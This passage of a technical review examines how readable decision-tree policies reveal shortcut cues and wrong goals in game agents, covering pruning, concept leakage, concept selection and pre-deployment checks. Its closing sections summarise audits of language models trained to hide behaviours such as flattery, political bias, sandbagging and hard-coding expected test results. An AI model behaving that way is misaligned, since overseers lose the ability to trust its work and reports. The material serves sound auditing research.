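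Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate how easily they could correct four kinds of Pong policy. The practitioners rated INTERPRETER's programs the easiest. However, these ratings measure how easy the programs looked to edit, because the questionnaire did not ask anyone to make a correction and the instructions said that participants need not read the policies carefully.

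### When the agent can rebuild the cue

Removing a relation may achieve little if the agent can calculate it from the remaining inputs. Delfosse and colleagues write that removing the distance to the opponent forces a SCoBot to rely on relevant features such as the ball. But if the inputs still include both paddles' heights, a network can recover that distance by subtracting one from the other.

Their own results show how well neural networks can approximate a comparison that has been removed. When they removed the relational functions, agents with a neural network as the action selector did significantly worse in only one of nine games, while agents with a decision tree did worse in six. Even a tree can approximate the missing comparison with a series of thresholds. Removing the opponent itself prevents this approximation.

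An agent can sometimes follow the same shortcut after a person removes a concept. In CoinRun, for example, a person might remove the end wall from the object list, but the agent can keep running right without seeing the wall, and training would still reward that policy in almost every level.

Pruning teaches an agent to use the intended cue only if policies that ignore this cue then earn clearly less reward. This is true in Pong, because once the opponent is pruned, only the ball's own coordinates show where the ball is. In CoinRun, the designer has to change the levels instead, as the SYMPOL developers did when they randomized DistShift.

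### When the agent needs the cue

The opponent's position also has a legitimate use in Pong. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert agent that aims the ball where the opponent is unlikely to reach it. They masked the opponent, the score and the left side of the board, and trained three standard DQN agents. Two learned from recordings of the expert and one by playing the masked game, but none learned to play well. The mask also hid the ball on that side, and the pruned SCoBots did well without the opponent, so this result does not show that an agent needs to see the opponent. But an agent that cannot see the opponent cannot choose shots based on the opponent's position.

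The recordings also led an agent that could not see the opponent to overrate shots to the centre. The expert tended to hit the ball there only when the opponent was stuck in a corner.

A similar problem could affect the SCoBot repair if someone removed the opponent from the list and distilled a new tree from the old network. The tree would have to imitate choices based on the opponent without having any information about it. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this by training a new network on the game's reward before distilling it.

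Switching a concept off in a finished policy, without any retraining, is riskier still. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) does this with a team of agents in a StarCraft battle and reports a 100% win rate for the unmodified team. Forcing either of two less important concepts to be permanently present or absent lowered the win rate to between 80% and 90%, and other concepts had larger effects. Each setting had only ten games, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single game.

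One alternative is to leave the opponent in the vocabulary and reward the agent for staying level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, but they give no scores for these agents in a modified game. Such an agent could still learn to use the opponent's position to aim.

### Someone has to know the intended cue

All these repairs depend on a person deciding that the agent should follow the ball. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of concepts, but their method has no information about what the designer intended. For two states *s* and *s*′, they define a distance

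*D*(*s*, *s*′) = max over actions *a* of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|,

where *Q* comes from a trained policy. The algorithm selects a limited number of concepts that distinguish states with a large *D*, and also states in which that policy chooses different actions.

The Pong vocabulary contains 228 yes-or-no concepts, including some about the opponent's height and its position relative to the ball. If the opponent's height separates the important states as well as the ball's height does, nothing in the algorithm favors using the ball. Its theoretical guarantees don't help, because they concern the return, which is nearly the same for both cues.

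### Pruning a tree by visit count and return

Another kind of pruning makes a finished tree smaller so that people can read it more easily. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, present an algorithm that assumes rarely visited nodes matter less. It works as follows:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
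3. Play the task again with the smaller tree, and accept the change if the average return is high enough.
4. If it is not, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

The minimum acceptable return is

*R*ₘᵢₙ = min(max(*R*ₗₐₛₜ − Δ, Φ), *R*₀ − Δ),

where *R*₀ is the original tree's return, *R*ₗₐₛₜ is the return after the last accepted change, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is the overall floor. Suppose *R*₀ is 100, Δ is 5 and Φ is 80. The first change must leave a return of at least 95. If it leaves 96, the next must leave at least 91, and so on down to 80.

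Ringer and Tokic include this check because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. The check can be noisy, though. In their lunar landing task, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32 leaves. Standard deviations at the reported tree sizes ranged from 91 to 164, so an average over a limited number of landings could easily miss the loss of an important branch.

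Even a perfectly accurate measurement would not make this method remove a shortcut, because following the shortcut costs almost nothing in the training game. Pruning can even create one. Take the earlier example of a game with 100 moves, in which two cues disagree on one move. With the ball as the intended cue and the opponent as the other, a tree could follow the ball perfectly like this:

```
if opponent.y < player.y:
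    if ball.y < player.y:   UP      # 49.5% of visits
    else:                   DOWN    #  0.5%
else:
    if ball.y < player.y:   UP      #  0.5%
    else:                   DOWN    # 49.5%
```

The algorithm would first try to remove the two leaves with 0.5% of visits each. Without them, the tests on the ball make no difference, and the tree shrinks to "up if the opponent is above the player, otherwise down". The score falls from 100 to 99, which is above the limit of 95, so the algorithm would accept this change even though it replaces a sound policy with the shortcut.

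A branch that turns back for a coin in CoinRun would be at even greater risk, because the agent would almost never visit it in ordinary levels.

How often an agent uses a node is a poor guide to the node's importance, even among nodes it uses often. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) divided the internal states of a network that plays Go on a 7 by 7 board into 64 groups and treated each group as a concept. Pravetz then disrupted one concept at a time by replacing the agent's moves with random legal moves whenever that concept was active. The most common concept covered 33.0% of positions, and disrupting it lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Another covered only 15.4%, but disrupting it lowered the win rate to 51.8%. These concepts have no human-readable names, so the experiment shows which ones matter for winning but not whether the agent wins for the right reason.

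The check on return could preserve the ball tests if it also included games against a frozen opponent. Removing the rare leaves would then greatly reduce return, so the algorithm would put them back. Ringer and Tokic measured return only in the original tasks, which were standard control problems and simulated robots. To add a suitable modified game, someone must already suspect the shortcut.

### Counting what a repair breaks

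An average score can hide new failures, because repaired ones offset them. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) counts the two separately for a robot policy. The researchers gave seven copies of the language model Claude Opus one faulty task each and let them edit the policy's weights. Only one edit, which stopped the robot from releasing a cube too early, passed the test on 64 new trials. It raised successes from 11 to 27, fixing 22 trials that had failed and breaking six that had succeeded.

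In a stacking task, an edit corrected the robot's decision, but the robot still failed because it had never learned to place the object. Editing a Pong program to move the paddle based on the ball instead of the opponent has the same limitation. The edit can give the program a better cue but cannot teach it to hit a steep shot.

A repaired policy's resemblance to an approved one is also an unreliable measure of how well the repair worked. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) compared automatic editors that tried to bring a hotel-pricing policy closer to a benchmark. The edited policy that best matched the benchmark's overall mix of prices earned $98.91 per available room in simulation, compared with $108.75 for the benchmark. A policy from another editor matched the mix less closely but earned $108.47. A policy can have the right mix of prices and still earn less if it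 charges them at the wrong times, just as a Pong agent can make the right number of upward moves and still miss the ball.

It helps to compare the old and new policies in the same states before the new one plays. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) does this in a survival game for edits to the part of a program that estimates hidden facts about the world. The new calculation runs beside the old program without affecting its actions, so both versions see the same states. Once an edit can change actions, it must pass a separate test of whether the agent still completes its goals.

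The one-variable edit in Pong would be especially easy to check this way because the original and edited programs choose different moves only when the ball and the opponent are on opposite sides of the threshold. A tester could collect those frames from normal games, continue play from each frame with each program, and count how often each program wins a point that the other loses.

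## How the choice of concepts limits what can be found

A readable policy can refer only to the concepts in its vocabulary. Delfosse and colleagues were able to find a test on the distance between the two Pong paddles because they had included that distance among the agent's concepts. Had they left it out, they might have read the tree and found nothing wrong. That would have been reassuring if the tree itself played the game, but if the tree only approximated another policy, that policy could still have relied on the distance.

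If the tree itself plays and receives only the listed concepts, it cannot use a shortcut that depends on a missing concept, so a reader has no such shortcut to find. For example, a Pong tree that never receives the opponent's position cannot use it to copy the opponent. The tree may still use a substitute from the remaining concepts.

If the tree copies a network that plays from pixels, a missing concept can hide a shortcut but does not stop the network from using it. The opponent's paddle is still in the network's input, and the network may follow it, but a tree without a concept for that paddle cannot represent this.

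### What the lists leave out

The SCoBots' list of relations includes distances, speeds and colour names, as well as the midpoint between two objects, the point on one object's path closest to another object, and a filter that keeps only the objects nearest the player.

Any list of concepts rules out some findings in advance. Delfosse and colleagues removed colour from the guided agents' concept lists in all nine games, so none of those agents could learn the kind of colour shortcut that ruined pixel agents in Boxing. In Freeway, the filter kept only the four nearest cars, so no rule could depend on the other six.

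The problem is worse when the list of concepts lacks an intended cue, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. An agent that receives only the positions of ghosts and pellets would have to learn by trial and error where it can turn. Its decision tree might contain a rule such as "go left at horizontal position 80", which a reader could understand only with a map and which would be wrong in another maze. The agent would also need the ghosts' colour to distinguish dangerous ghosts from the ones the player can eat.

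In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and a bar on the screen shows how much is left. The object lists that Kohler and colleagues used give *x* and *y* coordinates. If the bar shrinks while its left end stays in place, its coordinates never change, and INTERPRETER discards features that never change. No program built from the remaining features could then have a rule for surfacing when oxygen is low.

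The program they published has no such rule, but if the vocabulary could not express it, its absence is not evidence that the original network did not use the oxygen level. Adding the bar's width to the list of properties would fix this. Delfosse and colleagues mention width and height among the SCoBots' properties in their main text but omit them from the detailed list in the appendix.

### One network, two vocabularies

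Suppose a network plays Pong from pixels by moving up when the opponent's paddle is above its own and down otherwise. Someone distils it twice, using the same 10,000 frames. The first vocabulary contains the heights of the ball and the player, and the second also contains the opponent's height. The resulting trees are:

```
# first vocabulary
if ball.y < player.y:        UP
else:                        DOWN

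# second vocabulary
if opponent.y < player.y:    UP
else:                        DOWN
```

If the ball and the opponent are on the same side of the player in 9,900 frames, the first tree agrees with the network 99% of the time, and a reader would probably conclude that the network follows the ball. The second tree agrees in every frame and shows the shortcut.

The 100 disagreements contain a clue, because in all of them the ball and the opponent are on opposite sides. A reader without the second vocabulary could still notice that something is missing by comparing frames like these, which are identical except for the opponent's height (counted from the top of the screen):

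| Frame | Ball | Player | Opponent | Network's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 110 | 100 | up |
| B | 90 | 110 | 120 | down |

A and B are the same state in the first vocabulary, so no tree built from it, however large, can reproduce both moves. If the network always makes the same move for the same picture, this pair proves that the network uses something outside the vocabulary. The tester can then look for the missing cue by comparing the two pictures. Such pairs may be rare in normal play, so the tester might have to create them by editing the emulator's memory.

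### When the list has the facts but not the comparison

A vocabulary can also contain all the necessary facts and still make the rule hard to recognise. Suppose it lists the heights of both paddles but not the distance between them, and each test in the tree can use only one number. To check which paddle is higher, the tree could divide the player's 156-pixel range into 39 bands of 4 pixels and use a different threshold for the opponent in each band. This takes 38 tests to separate the bands and 39 for the thresholds, and the result is still wrong by up to 2 pixels. A reader would have trouble recognising the shortcut in those 77 tests, whereas a tree that could use the distance would need only one.

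This helps explain why Delfosse and colleagues found that removing the relations lowered their decision trees' scores in six of nine games but their neural networks' scores in only one, Seaquest. They did not measure how easily people could read the trees.

The Seaquest result is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of pruned concepts. According to that list, the guided Seaquest agents had no relations, yet they scored more than twice as high as the unguided ones. The experiment that removed the relations presumably started from the unguided agents' longer list. It may be that some relations help but a long list of them lowers scores.

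### When a value contains more than its name

Unlike the concepts discussed so far, those that a neural network estimates from pixels may not mean what their names suggest. Concept leakage occurs when a learned concept value also contains information that the named concept does not.

Suppose a network estimates whether the ball is above the player and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

| Ball | Opponent | Learned value of "ball above player" |
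|---|---|---|
| above | above | 0.9 |
| above | below | 0.7 |
| below | above | 0.3 |
| below | below | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept is correct every time. But the exact value also reveals where the opponent is, and a tree can use that:

```
if ball_above > 0.8:      UP
elif ball_above > 0.5:    DOWN
elif ball_above > 0.2:    UP
else:                     DOWN
```

This tree refers only to the ball, but it moves the player up exactly when the opponent is above. A careful reader might wonder why the move changes back and forth as the value falls. In a larger tree, with these tests scattered among others, the pattern would be easy to miss.

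Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a way to measure this. Let *c* be the true value of a concept, *ĉ* the learned value and *y* the output the model has to produce. Their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

*H*(*y*) is the entropy of *y*, a measure of its uncertainty, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the value reduces that uncertainty. The score is positive if the learned value predicts the output better than the true concept does. A second score compares how well the learned concepts predict one another with how well the true concepts do.

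Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on eight image and tabular datasets, none of them games. They measured how much accuracy a model lost when they replaced its learned concept values with the true ones. A loss suggests that the model had relied on extra information in the learned values. The correlation between the first score and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

The score could badly understate the problem in Pong. Suppose *y* is the move chosen by the tree above, up and down are equally common, and the ball and the opponent are on the same side in 99% of states. The learned value removes all uncertainty about the move, but the true position of the ball already removes 92% of it, because the two cues nearly always agree. The score is therefore 0.08 out of 1, even though the tree follows only the opponent. If the cues agreed half the time, the score would be 1. A tester would have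 to measure leakage in a modified game that breaks the correlation.

Leakage also tends to be worse when the vocabulary is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained models with three levels of penalty for wrong concept values. The incomplete set produced more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Training pushes the missing information into the remaining concepts, so if a learned vocabulary for Ms. Pac-Man left out the maze, its values for the ghosts might also encode information about the maze.

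Leakage also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the last stage of the model was too simple for the task. This is a problem for anyone who trains a small, readable policy together with the concepts.

### Preventing leakage, or putting it to use

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the policy receives it, and to train the concept network separately from the policy. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction. In the Pong example, rounding turns 0.9 and 0.7 into 1 and the other two values into 0, so the same tree would start to follow the ball.

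*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) states that binary concepts leak more than continuous ones, and attributes this finding to a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues. Another recent paper describes the same study as showing leakage through continuous values, which is more plausible because a value that can only be 0 or 1 can carry little extra information.

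Rounding does not suit a concept such as the ball's height, which needs a range of values. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) suggest an alternative in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They point out that ordinary training requires each learned value to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. In the worst case, the representation of one concept could encode the entire input. Their method adds a penalty for any difference between the learned representation and one calculated from the true concept alone. In the Pong example, 0.9 and 0.7 stand for the same true concept, so the penalty would push them closer together.

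The paper that describes Mahinpei's study differently is Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which argues that trying to eliminate leakage is often a mistake. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the named concepts may be too inaccurate to be useful. Leakage is benign, on this account, if it meets two conditions:

- The extra information makes up for what the named concepts lack.
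- Each named concept stays in its own part of the representation, so that a person can correct it without disturbing the rest.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises wrong answers given after someone has set every named concept to its true value. In a bird classification task with only 22 named concepts, a model with 500 additional, unnamed values reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. It predicted the named concepts almost as well as that model, and its accuracy improved when people corrected them.

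The two models even seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each bird species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five values with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. The average was 4.45 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random seed.

This argument for leakage is good for a tool that helps an expert identify birds, but much weaker for a tool meant to find shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn and calls the concern legitimate, but sets it aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. With 500 unnamed values, a Pong agent could follow the opponent without any named concept showing it. An inaccurate model limited to the named concepts may be more informative to a reader looking for a wrong cue, because its poor score is a sign that the list of concepts lacks something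 the task needs.

### Objects from memory and objects from pixels

The known Pong finding does not have this problem, because OCAtari can read exact positions from the emulator's memory. The game calculates the ball's height, and training the agent cannot change how it does so. When a tree tests `ball.y`, the value is the ball's height and contains no hidden signal about the opponent, though the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated.

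A learned detector offers no such assurance, even if it doesn't leak. A network trained to report the ball's height could get it nearly right by looking at the opponent's paddle. The shortcut would then be inside the detector, and every rule in the tree would appear to use the ball. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment on image classifiers that makes this plausible. When researchers hid the part of a picture that contained a concept, the models still output values for that concept. The equivalent test in Pong would be to move only the opponent's paddle and see whether the ball's reported height changes.

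This seems less likely with a detector that draws a box around each object, because it has to locate the ball itself. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) gave SCoBots such a detector in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. The detector learns to find moving objects without labels, sorts them into categories and tracks them from frame to frame. They then distilled the agent's network into if-then rules.

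In Pong, the best rule set scored 14.4 with detected objects and 15.0 with exact ones. The gap was much larger in Boxing, where the best score with detected objects was 51.8, compared with 91.2 for the same set-up with exact objects. All these scores are from the normal games, so they do not show which cues the agents used.

The detector's errors could encourage a shortcut. In Pong, it often missed the ball, and the relation extractor fills in zeros for missing objects. If the detector finds the opponent's paddle more reliably, an agent could do better by relying on the paddle instead. In Skiing, the detector classified many trees as the player, so a rule about "the player's position" could really be about a tree. Grandien and colleagues did not train agents in Skiing, partly because of these errors and partly because the game's reward is long delayed.

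The detector also leaves fewer concepts to work with, because it supplies only location and category, and not orientation, which matters in Skiing. Grandien and colleagues add that their rule sets are hard to interpret anyway, because there are many rules and several with conflicting actions can apply at once.

Delfosse and colleagues simulated a faulty detector by dropping 5% of objects and adding random errors to object positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents with neural action selectors learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This suggests that these agents can tolerate random errors, but errors like the misclassified trees depend on what is on the screen, so an agent can learn to exploit them.

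### Letting an algorithm choose the concepts

People chose the vocabularies in the Pong studies, and they could easily have left out the opponent. The selection algorithm of Raman and colleagues would not necessarily do better. It uses their distance *D* between two states, the largest difference in *Q* for any action. Let *Y* be 1 if at least one selected concept differs between the two states and 0 otherwise. The algorithm selects at most *k* concepts to

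minimise Σ *D*(*s*, *s*′) · (1 − *Y*(*s*, *s*′)).

A set of concepts incurs a penalty whenever it fails to distinguish two states with very different prospects. The selected concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the trained policy chooses different actions.

A shortcut cue could easily exceed the required 75%. Suppose half the states in Pong call for moving up and half for moving down, and the concept "opponent above player" indicates the right move in 99% of each half. Two states that call for different moves differ on this concept if it is right in both or wrong in both, which has a probability of 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%.

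If "ball above player" is always right, it separates 100% of the pairs, and an algorithm with room for only one concept would choose it. The result can change when a network detects the concepts from pixels. If the network gets the ball concept wrong in 5% of states, that concept separates only 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the pairs. If the network detects the larger paddle perfectly, the opponent concept still separates 98%, so the algorithm would choose it instead. One version of the algorithm accounts for the accuracy of each concept in this way, so it would tend to choose whichever cue is easier to detect.

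In the experiments, *k* was a quarter of the bank, or 57 of the 228 Pong concepts. A selection that large could include concepts about both the ball and the opponent, and training would then determine which ones the policy uses. Raman and colleagues do not report which Pong concepts the algorithm picked. With exact concept values, their method beat the simpler selection methods in four of five tasks, all except Pong. With learned values, it was among the best in Pong too. The policy received these learned values as unrounded scores, so leakage could have affected the results.

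The guarantee on the return is also very loose. Let *ε* be the largest *D* between any two states that the selected concepts fail to separate. The loss in expected return is then at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*)². With *γ* = 0.99, the bound is 20,000*ε*, which is far more than an agent could lose in Pong unless *ε* is tiny. The proof that the algorithm finds the smallest possible *ε* depends on a constraint that Raman and colleagues dropped in practice because it lowered performance.

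Selecting concepts from training data has a more basic weakness when the intended cue never varies. If the goal is in the same place in every training room, as it was in DistShift, a concept for its position has the same value in every state. It separates no pairs, so selecting it can't reduce the penalty. If the algorithm leaves it out, an agent restricted to the chosen concepts can't respond when someone moves the goal. A designer can prevent this by including the intended cue, whatever the algorithm selects, and varying it during training so that the agent can learn to use it.

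## Whether reading policies can serve as a check before deployment

A developer with a newly trained agent could combine the methods from the Pong and DistShift studies into a routine check for wrong cues and wrong goals. Unlike the researchers, who wrote about faults they had already found, the developer would not know whether the agent had one.

### A procedure in six steps

The check could go like this:

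1. Obtain a readable policy, by training one directly or by distilling the agent's network.
2. List the cues that the policy uses, and count how often each one changes a decision.
3. Compare them with a list of intended cues that the designer wrote before reading the policy. Mark every unexpected cue and every intended cue that is missing.
4. For each mark, build a modified game that breaks the suspected correlation, and a control game with a similar change that leaves it intact.
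5. Run the original agent in both games.
6. Repair the agent, read its new policy and test it again, partly in modified games that nobody used to design the repair.

Obtaining a readable policy is quick in simple games. INTERPRETER, the distillation method of Kohler and colleagues, takes a few minutes, mostly spent playing the game. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules for agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. This took about 20 seconds for Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and 30 minutes for a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah. However, if the network itself will be deployed, a distilled tree can only suggest what to test, because the tree and the network may follow different cues.

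A computer can list the cues by searching the program for variable names, and count the decisions that change when one cue changes. The list covers only the concepts in the vocabulary.

Comparing the cues with the designer's intentions takes the most judgement and has the least evidence behind it. Delfosse and colleagues noticed the opponent's paddle in their Pong tree, and the SYMPOL developers noticed that their DistShift tree had no test for the goal. Both groups were experts reading the output of their own methods, and nobody has measured how many other readers would have noticed the same things. Readers can also easily justify a cue after seeing it. For instance, they could assume that a Pong agent watches the opponent in order to aim. The designer should therefore write down the intended cues before reading the policy.

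The Pong test with a frozen opponent shows that an experimenter can use a suspicious rule in a policy to design a modified game. Blüml and colleagues found that agents also failed in many other modified Atari games, but the experimenters apparently chose most of those changes without using a policy as a guide.

Running the original agent in Pong gave clear scores, but no control changed the opponent's appearance while keeping its movements the same. For DistShift, the developers showed only two failed runs.

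Both Pong repairs worked, but the researchers tested each one in a modified game designed to expose the fault they had just removed. In DistShift, the repaired tree's code suggests that the agent would step into lava in one rare arrangement, and nobody has reported testing this.

### How much a clean result would tell a developer

Suppose the check finds nothing wrong. How reassuring this is depends on two rates. The detection rate *D* is the share of agents with a wrong goal that the check flags. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound agents that it flags. If a proportion *p* of all agents have a wrong goal, then by Bayes' rule

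*P*(wrong goal | clean result) = *p*(1 − *D*) / [*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)].

As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000 agents, of which 100 have a wrong goal. With *D* = 80% and *F* = 10%, the check flags 80 of the faulty agents and 90 of the sound ones. That leaves 830 clean results, and 20 of those agents, or 2.4%, have a wrong goal. Other rates give quite different answers:

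| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong goals among clean results | Wrong goals among flagged agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 80% | 50% | 4.3% | 15% |
| 30% | 10% | 8.0% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the check flags sound and faulty agents equally often, so a clean result leaves the developer exactly where they started.

A reader's false alarms do less harm than misses, because an agent that the reader passes is not tested again, while most sound agents that the reader flags should pass the test in a modified game. False alarms do add the work of building those games. If readers identify the right cue in 80% of faulty agents, and the modified game exposes the fault in 90% of those, the whole check finds only 72% of faulty agents.

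Two cases, Pong and DistShift, are far too few to estimate the detection rate *D*. A check that finds only 23% of wrong goals would succeed in both of two unbiased trials about one time in 20. These cases are also a biased sample, because researchers tend to publish the faults they find. If readers found all of 20 planted faults, the detection rate would be above 86% with 95% confidence.

Anyone who reports these rates should also give the hours spent extracting the policy, reading it and building the games. The readers' skill matters too, because a rate that a method's inventors achieved may not hold for an engineer who has never seen one of its trees.

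### What researchers have asked readers to do

Researchers have many readable policies to test people on. Saulières lists 54 works that build an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit one to an existing agent. But studies of readers have mostly measured whether people can follow a policy or how they rate it.

In the INTERPRETER study, Kohler and colleagues showed 19 machine-learning practitioners four policies for Pong: an INTERPRETER program, a set of SCoBot rules, a set of logic rules and a group of polynomial equations. Besides ease of correction, the practitioners rated from 0 to 10 how well they could tell which properties mattered, how well they could follow how the policy used each property, and how much they trusted it to choose the right action for the right reasons. They rated the INTERPRETER program highest on all of these.

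The question about trust comes closest to a check for wrong cues, but it measures opinion. Nobody asked the practitioners whether any of the policies relied on the wrong object. The Pong program that Kohler and colleagues publish contains a test on the opponent's paddle. If the practitioners saw that program, one more question would have shown how many noticed the test.

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) gave a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In four trials, each person saw a game state and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust.

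This measures how well people can follow a tree, not whether they can find a fault in it. The features came from a neural network and have no names. The tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A participant could answer every question correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing whether feature 12 had anything to do with ghosts. *ReShap*, from November 2026, still uses the same two tasks, inferring actions and rating trust.

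Because studies with people are expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2025) proposed two measurements that need no human readers. It uses the time a policy takes to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

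The researchers first "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. A network's matrix multiplication, which normally takes one line, became a long series of products and sums. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same score however many parameters they had. The researchers fitted roughly 40,000 small policies. In simple control tasks, trees did better than networks on computing time, but a network could do better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

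Size is more relevant than computing time when checking for wrong goals, because a bad rule could be on any branch and someone has to read them all. But neither measurement reflects what a reader would find. In the four-line Pong program at the start of this account, replacing `ball.y` with `opponent.y` adds four bytes and leaves the computing time unchanged, so by both measurements the program would seem almost exactly as interpretable as before.

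Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models to rate their rules on 15 questions about interpretability. They leave it to future work to test whether people would agree with the ratings.

### Experiments with planted faults

Nobody appears to have run a blind test in which people read game agents' policies and had to pick out the agents with a wrong goal. A few similar experiments used videos or other explanations instead of readable policies.

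*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with Space Invaders. People who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, then watched a normal agent and one with a planted flaw, without knowing which was which. The researchers told them that the flawed agent had a sensor malfunction and asked which of four kinds of object it could not see. The participants then studied 20 explanations, which were pictures showing how a scene would have to change for the agent to act differently, and assessed the agents again. Unlike these participants, a developer checking an agent before deployment would not know that one of two agents was faulty, or have four possible faults to choose from.

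*ASQ-IT* (2023) tested 13 people from a university who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. They had to identify what triggered an agent's faulty behaviour, again choosing from four options. Eight could search for clips of the agent's behaviour, and five watched a fixed summary. The sample is too small for a useful detection rate. The later version, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), explains that the researchers chose a debugging task because they expected repeated searching to help with it.

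*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has a better comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, then compared how well each group recognised why an agent had failed. But the participants were explaining a failure that had already happened, and a check before deployment has to find failures before they happen.

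Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative of these experiments, reported in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants then saw explanations of single decisions and had to say which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

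| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Importance map | 22.5% |

The forecast helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, because only that agent's forecast showed negative rewards. For the other three goals, people who saw the forecast performed close to chance.

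Even with the videos, participants recognised the agent that was trying to die in only 45 of 100 answers. In 28 they thought it was pursuing energy pills and ghosts, and in 21 that it was trying to survive. Some clips may have been misleading, since Towers and colleagues mention that the agents occasionally pursued their own goals poorly.

Among people who saw a sentence about the next action, those who felt very confident were right 20.8% of the time, less often than chance. No personal characteristic, including prior knowledge of AI or of the game, predicted who would do well. A whole decision tree contains much more information than an explanation of one move, so its readers might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to accept a reader's confidence as evidence that a policy is sound.

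Towers and colleagues knew the right answers because they had chosen the rewards. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal, so knowing the reward does not reveal the right answer. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for the sub-goals that an agent pursues along the way, and reports no known objective method for determining them. An experimenter who deliberately trains agents to pursue wrong goals would have to confirm those goals by watching the agents in modified games.

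### Blind audits of language models

Researchers have run larger blind tests on language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. One version always flattered the user, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that each target had a hidden behaviour, but not which one. It talked to the target, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tool.

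With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the target's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession.

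Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets and 22.2% for the hardest. The detection rate from an experiment that planted all its faults in one way might therefore not hold elsewhere.

Sometimes the auditor had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can label, found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Someone reading a Pong tree might likewise see a test on the opponent's paddle and not realise that it replaces a test on the ball.

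Every target in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure a false-alarm rate. Ten guesses is also a lenient standard, because each guess might require its own modified version of the game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had human teams look for models that deliberately underperformed. It also included models that did not, and a team could win only if it did not accuse them.

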